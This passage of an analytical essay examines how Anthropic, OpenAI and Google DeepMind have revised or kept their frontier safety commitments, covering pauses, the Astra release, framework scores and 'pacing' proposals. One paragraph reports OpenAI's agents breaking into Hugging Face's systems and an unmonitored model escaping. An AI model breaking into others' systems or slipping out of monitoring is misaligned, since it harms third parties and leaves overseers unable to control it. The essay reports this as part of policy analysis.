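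Some of the lessons are arguments against racing. Hatz describes a study by Ord of how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with security as strict as the Manhattan Project's, an AI project's rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. His conclusion is a direct objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to win a lead and use it for safety work.

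Hatz also thinks nuclear history makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed, but serious people, including Niels Bohr, had supported the idea of international control. Cohn found that learning nuclear strategy narrowed what she could think about, but an AI researcher who reads this history may see more options. However, Hatz selected studies that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so she was likely to find it useful. Her review can't show how often the comparison has misled officials.

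Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also doubt that treating AI as a security issue has to make rivalry worse. They point to biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme partly out of self-interest, to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and governments then negotiated a ban. They also note that governments can require AI companies to report their test results without declaring an emergency, as they do with drug and aircraft makers.

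*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the EU and China, and argues that all three treat AI as a security matter but that their responses depend on their existing institutions. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, thinks the contest between the United States and China could still be more like the rivalry between Apple and Huawei than one between weapons makers. But as his title suggests, if enough people in both countries insist that the contest is military, their governments may prepare for a military one.

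The charge is that safety language helps AI companies race. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons would defeat it if they meant that the people who set the pace did not need safety language to persuade themselves or others. One sign of this would be that companies that never use such language raise money, hire researchers and avoid regulation as easily as those that use it constantly. If the language makes any of these easier, it helps companies race, even if AI has little in common with nuclear weapons.

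## What AI companies have done under their safety commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have now revised their frameworks often enough, and built dangerous enough models, to give some evidence on whether companies keep their safety commitments when that means delaying a model they want, or weaken them once they become burdensome.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. It promised to manage its finances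 so it could afford a pause, and expected the policy to start constraining it within a year or two.

Anthropic also said that, in judging how much danger its model added, it would not count the danger from other companies' models as part of the background, because that could start a "race to the bottom". It kept an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments before using this exception.

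| Anthropic's policy | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | A rival's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk |
| March 2025 | "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
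| July 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in certain competitive situations | On its recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reversed the 2023 position on rivals. Anthropic reasoned that if another company was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic's own model would add little to it. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause about rivals uses the same reasoning, and both policies have the same weakness, because the small risks that several companies each add can accumulate.

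The promise to pause training was still in force in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. This is decent evidence that the commitment changed what the company built. But also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal one. That may well be right, but Anthropic could expect some suspicion for revising the standard in the month it had to meet it.

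In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with only a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and the later levels might need security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

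This closely fits the critics' prediction. By its own account, Anthropic met level 3 at a reasonable cost, and it withdrew the promise before reaching the levels it expected to cost much more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation it was written for, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic could reply that it always reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval, and that it published each change. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. If a company can withdraw a promise shortly before keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise gives much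 less assurance than its wording suggests.

Anthropic deserves some credit for rewriting its promise openly, so that outsiders can see what it gave up. It says it could have defined levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to comply with, but decided that this would defeat the purpose. Robert McNamara's staff probably set a similarly easy standard when they chose a level of destruction that 1,200 missiles could achieve.

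Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, and that delay lasts until it no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is the case that worries people most. The second condition is also hard to meet. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong measures, the chance that all four did would be 41 per cent. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances (Anthropic 2026, list of revisions), though any company can do that without a policy.

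Anthropic changed its definition of a catastrophe too. In 2023 its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2026 it wrote of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The newer definition describes larger disasters but no longer mentions deaths. Anthropic says it wanted to avoid adopting a specific legal definition, and it still describes one of its weapons thresholds by comparison with COVID-19, so the change is weak evidence that its staff have stopped thinking about victims.

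### OpenAI and the release of Astra

OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025 and then slowed down under them in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but would now release "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This changed less than it seems, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. The bigger change was a clause about rivals, under which OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk".

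Yet OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also required the company to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for such a model. One way for a model to reach that threshold is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

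Sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and released the model two days later.

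This is the best example available to defenders of safety language. OpenAI set the threshold long before it saw the results, and although the model was valuable, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release. The precautions also require substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

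Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, however, and OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On 18 August, some training and testing was continuing under new security rules, while many other tasks remained paused. This kept the promise to "halt further development" only if the new rules were the safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI wrote the rules and decided that they were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework itself.

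An accident may have contributed more to the pause than the threshold did. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company with no safety framework might also have stopped to repair its systems after such a break-in. To tell the two causes apart, an outsider would need to see OpenAI's release plans from before the break-in and how they changed after 7 August.

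OpenAI released Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI has other safeguards that might catch some of the attempts Astra didn't refuse.

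Barkett and colleagues distinguish learning from drift by what prompted a revision. OpenAI's new monitoring counts as learning under this test. The clauses about rivals look more like drift, except that both companies wrote them in anticipation of what a rival might do. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 is also hard to classify, because the company loosened a rule in response to something it had learned about its safety work. It extended the interval between full tests from three months to six after finding that frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

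### Google DeepMind and the scores

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026. The latest revision added lower "tracked" capability levels, so the company starts to watch some dangers earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that revision, calls it an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must approve a safety case before DeepMind releases a model widely. DeepMind also says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. That is a weaker statement than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because a measure that doesn't bring its full benefit can still be worth taking alone.

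*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

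| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risk | 17% | 39% |

At least one company had already promised each practice in the right-hand column, so the gap between the columns counts against the excuse that nobody knows how to do better. The gap is widest for governance, which needs no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that the frameworks lack the numbers an inspector would need.

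Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that several measure their risks relative to competitors. They conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold the company accountable.

The scores rate written safety policies, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. OpenAI got 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, although the company's leaders can make decisions without the group. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its 34 per cent applies to the earlier version.

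Regulation could further weaken companies' safety frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A mandatory minimum standard for every company would remove much of that incentive.

### A restricted model and a larger budget

Anthropic also held back a model in April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic asked these organisations to use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was better at finding them.

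On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay was short but useful, because software companies used part of it to repair flaws. But the thresholds in Anthropic's policy mainly cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, so the decision to hold back a model because of its hacking ability looks more like the company's own judgment than a requirement of its written commitments.

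The companies have shown no similar hesitation in their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans for 2026 that Fortune listed in October add up to as much as $740 billion, about 80 per cent more. Some of this money is for serving existing customers rather than training more powerful models. Still, a company that expected its safety commitments to stop it for long would probably be more careful about buying equipment that loses value while idle.

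### "Pacing" and stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

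In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

OpenAI put "pacing" in the title of its August announcement. Runners pace themselves so that they can finish a race, so the word makes slowing down sound sensible but also implies that everyone will keep running. "Pause" leaves more room to ask whether to start again. OpenAI ended the announcement by writing that its ability to control its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities, which makes safety sound like another competitor in the race.

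The point about the word is fair, but it doesn't show that the word has stopped anyone from thinking. OpenAI also wrote plainly of a "two-week pause" in the same announcement. Amodei rejects a general pause by name, whereas Cohn's strategists left the word "peace" out of their discussions.

The proposed wait could also restrain companies more than it seems to. If a company needs twelve months to build each generation of models, a three-month wait makes the cycle a quarter longer. If AI does so much of the work that a generation takes only two months, the same wait makes the cycle two and a half times as long. The rule would slow development most when it was fastest, which is when people would most need time to check the models.

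The government has so far settled for deadlines that a company could meet without delaying any model. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines follow from a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

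David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Like the critics of safety language, Sacks suspects that the companies' warnings serve their own interests, although he wants fewer limits and most of the critics want more. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one. Anthropic recommends in its own policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary compliance work, which partly addresses the concern. A better test of the large companies' motives would be whether they still supported the law after it blocked one of their own training runs.

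#### The comparison with arms control

One could compare pacing AI development to arms control, and stopping it to disarmament. Arms controllers assumed that the rivalry would continue and tried to make it safer, and people who talk of pacing assume that companies will continue to build stronger AI. In both cases the moderate proposal comes from insiders and makes the radical one look irresponsible. There could also be a bargain like the one over New START, in which the government would accept modest limits and the companies would get public approval for everything the limits allow.

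On this view, pacing may be even weaker than arms control. New START capped the number of deployed strategic warheads while it lasted, but a rule that only makes companies wait between models doesn't limit how powerful the models eventually become.

The opposite answer is that stopping would differ from nuclear disarmament, which means persuading governments to destroy weapons they own and rely on. Nobody yet owns a superintelligence, so an agreement not to build one would be more like the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences before either side had built many. Pacing would also create much of what a government needs to stop development. Once it has evaluators inside the companies and the legal power to block one dangerous training run, it could use them to block all such runs. Without them, a pause would depend on the companies' promises, and Anthropic has already shown that a company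 can change its promises.

The second answer seems stronger for Amodei's proposals than for the accord, because only the proposals would let a government stop a company that wanted to continue. It is unclear whether officials would use that power against a leading American company with a Chinese rival close behind.

### Did the warnings help start the race?

Some critics think safety advocates sped up AI long before anyone wrote a safety framework. People who feared powerful AI helped to create or finance DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which warned about the dangers of superintelligence, and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to work on AI risk, also invested early in DeepMind. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project,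 a foundation concerned about the risks of advanced AI, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety later founded Anthropic.

This record shows that the warnings helped particular companies early on, but not how much later powerful AI would have arrived without the warnings. Google and other large firms had commercial reasons to develop the technology, and investors might have backed similar laboratories a few years later. Advocates can add that the same warnings drew people into technical safety research, and that laboratories founded by people without such fears might have published no safety frameworks.

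Suppose the warnings brought powerful AI forward by three years but doubled the number of researchers working on its dangers. Whether that was a good trade depends on whether the problem mainly needed more people or more time. Safety researchers disagree about this. Some think current methods are making steady progress, while others doubt that even a century of work would be enough.

The critics' argument is stronger as a caution about governments. An official who hears that AI will decide the future of humanity may conclude that the armed forces should have it first. AI safety advocates reply that governments could do more to speed up safety research than to speed up AI itself, because companies already spend vastly more on making AI powerful than anyone spends on making it safe. But the official may still prefer to spend the money on military AI.

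### What the public thinks of the speed

Most Americans don't need technical vocabulary to form a view on the pace of AI development. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties thought it was too fast.

On this point the public is closer to the employees who signed the July letter than to the companies' spending plans. This agreement may be shallow, though. Someone who answers "too fast" may be worried about jobs, schools or extinction, and we can't tell from the answer how much slower would be slow enough. A legislator needs something more exact, such as a threshold or a 90-day wait, so has to return to the experts' terms.

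A pollster could test whether the choice of term changes people's answers by describing the same 90-day wait as "pacing" AI development to half of a sample and as "pausing" it to the other half.
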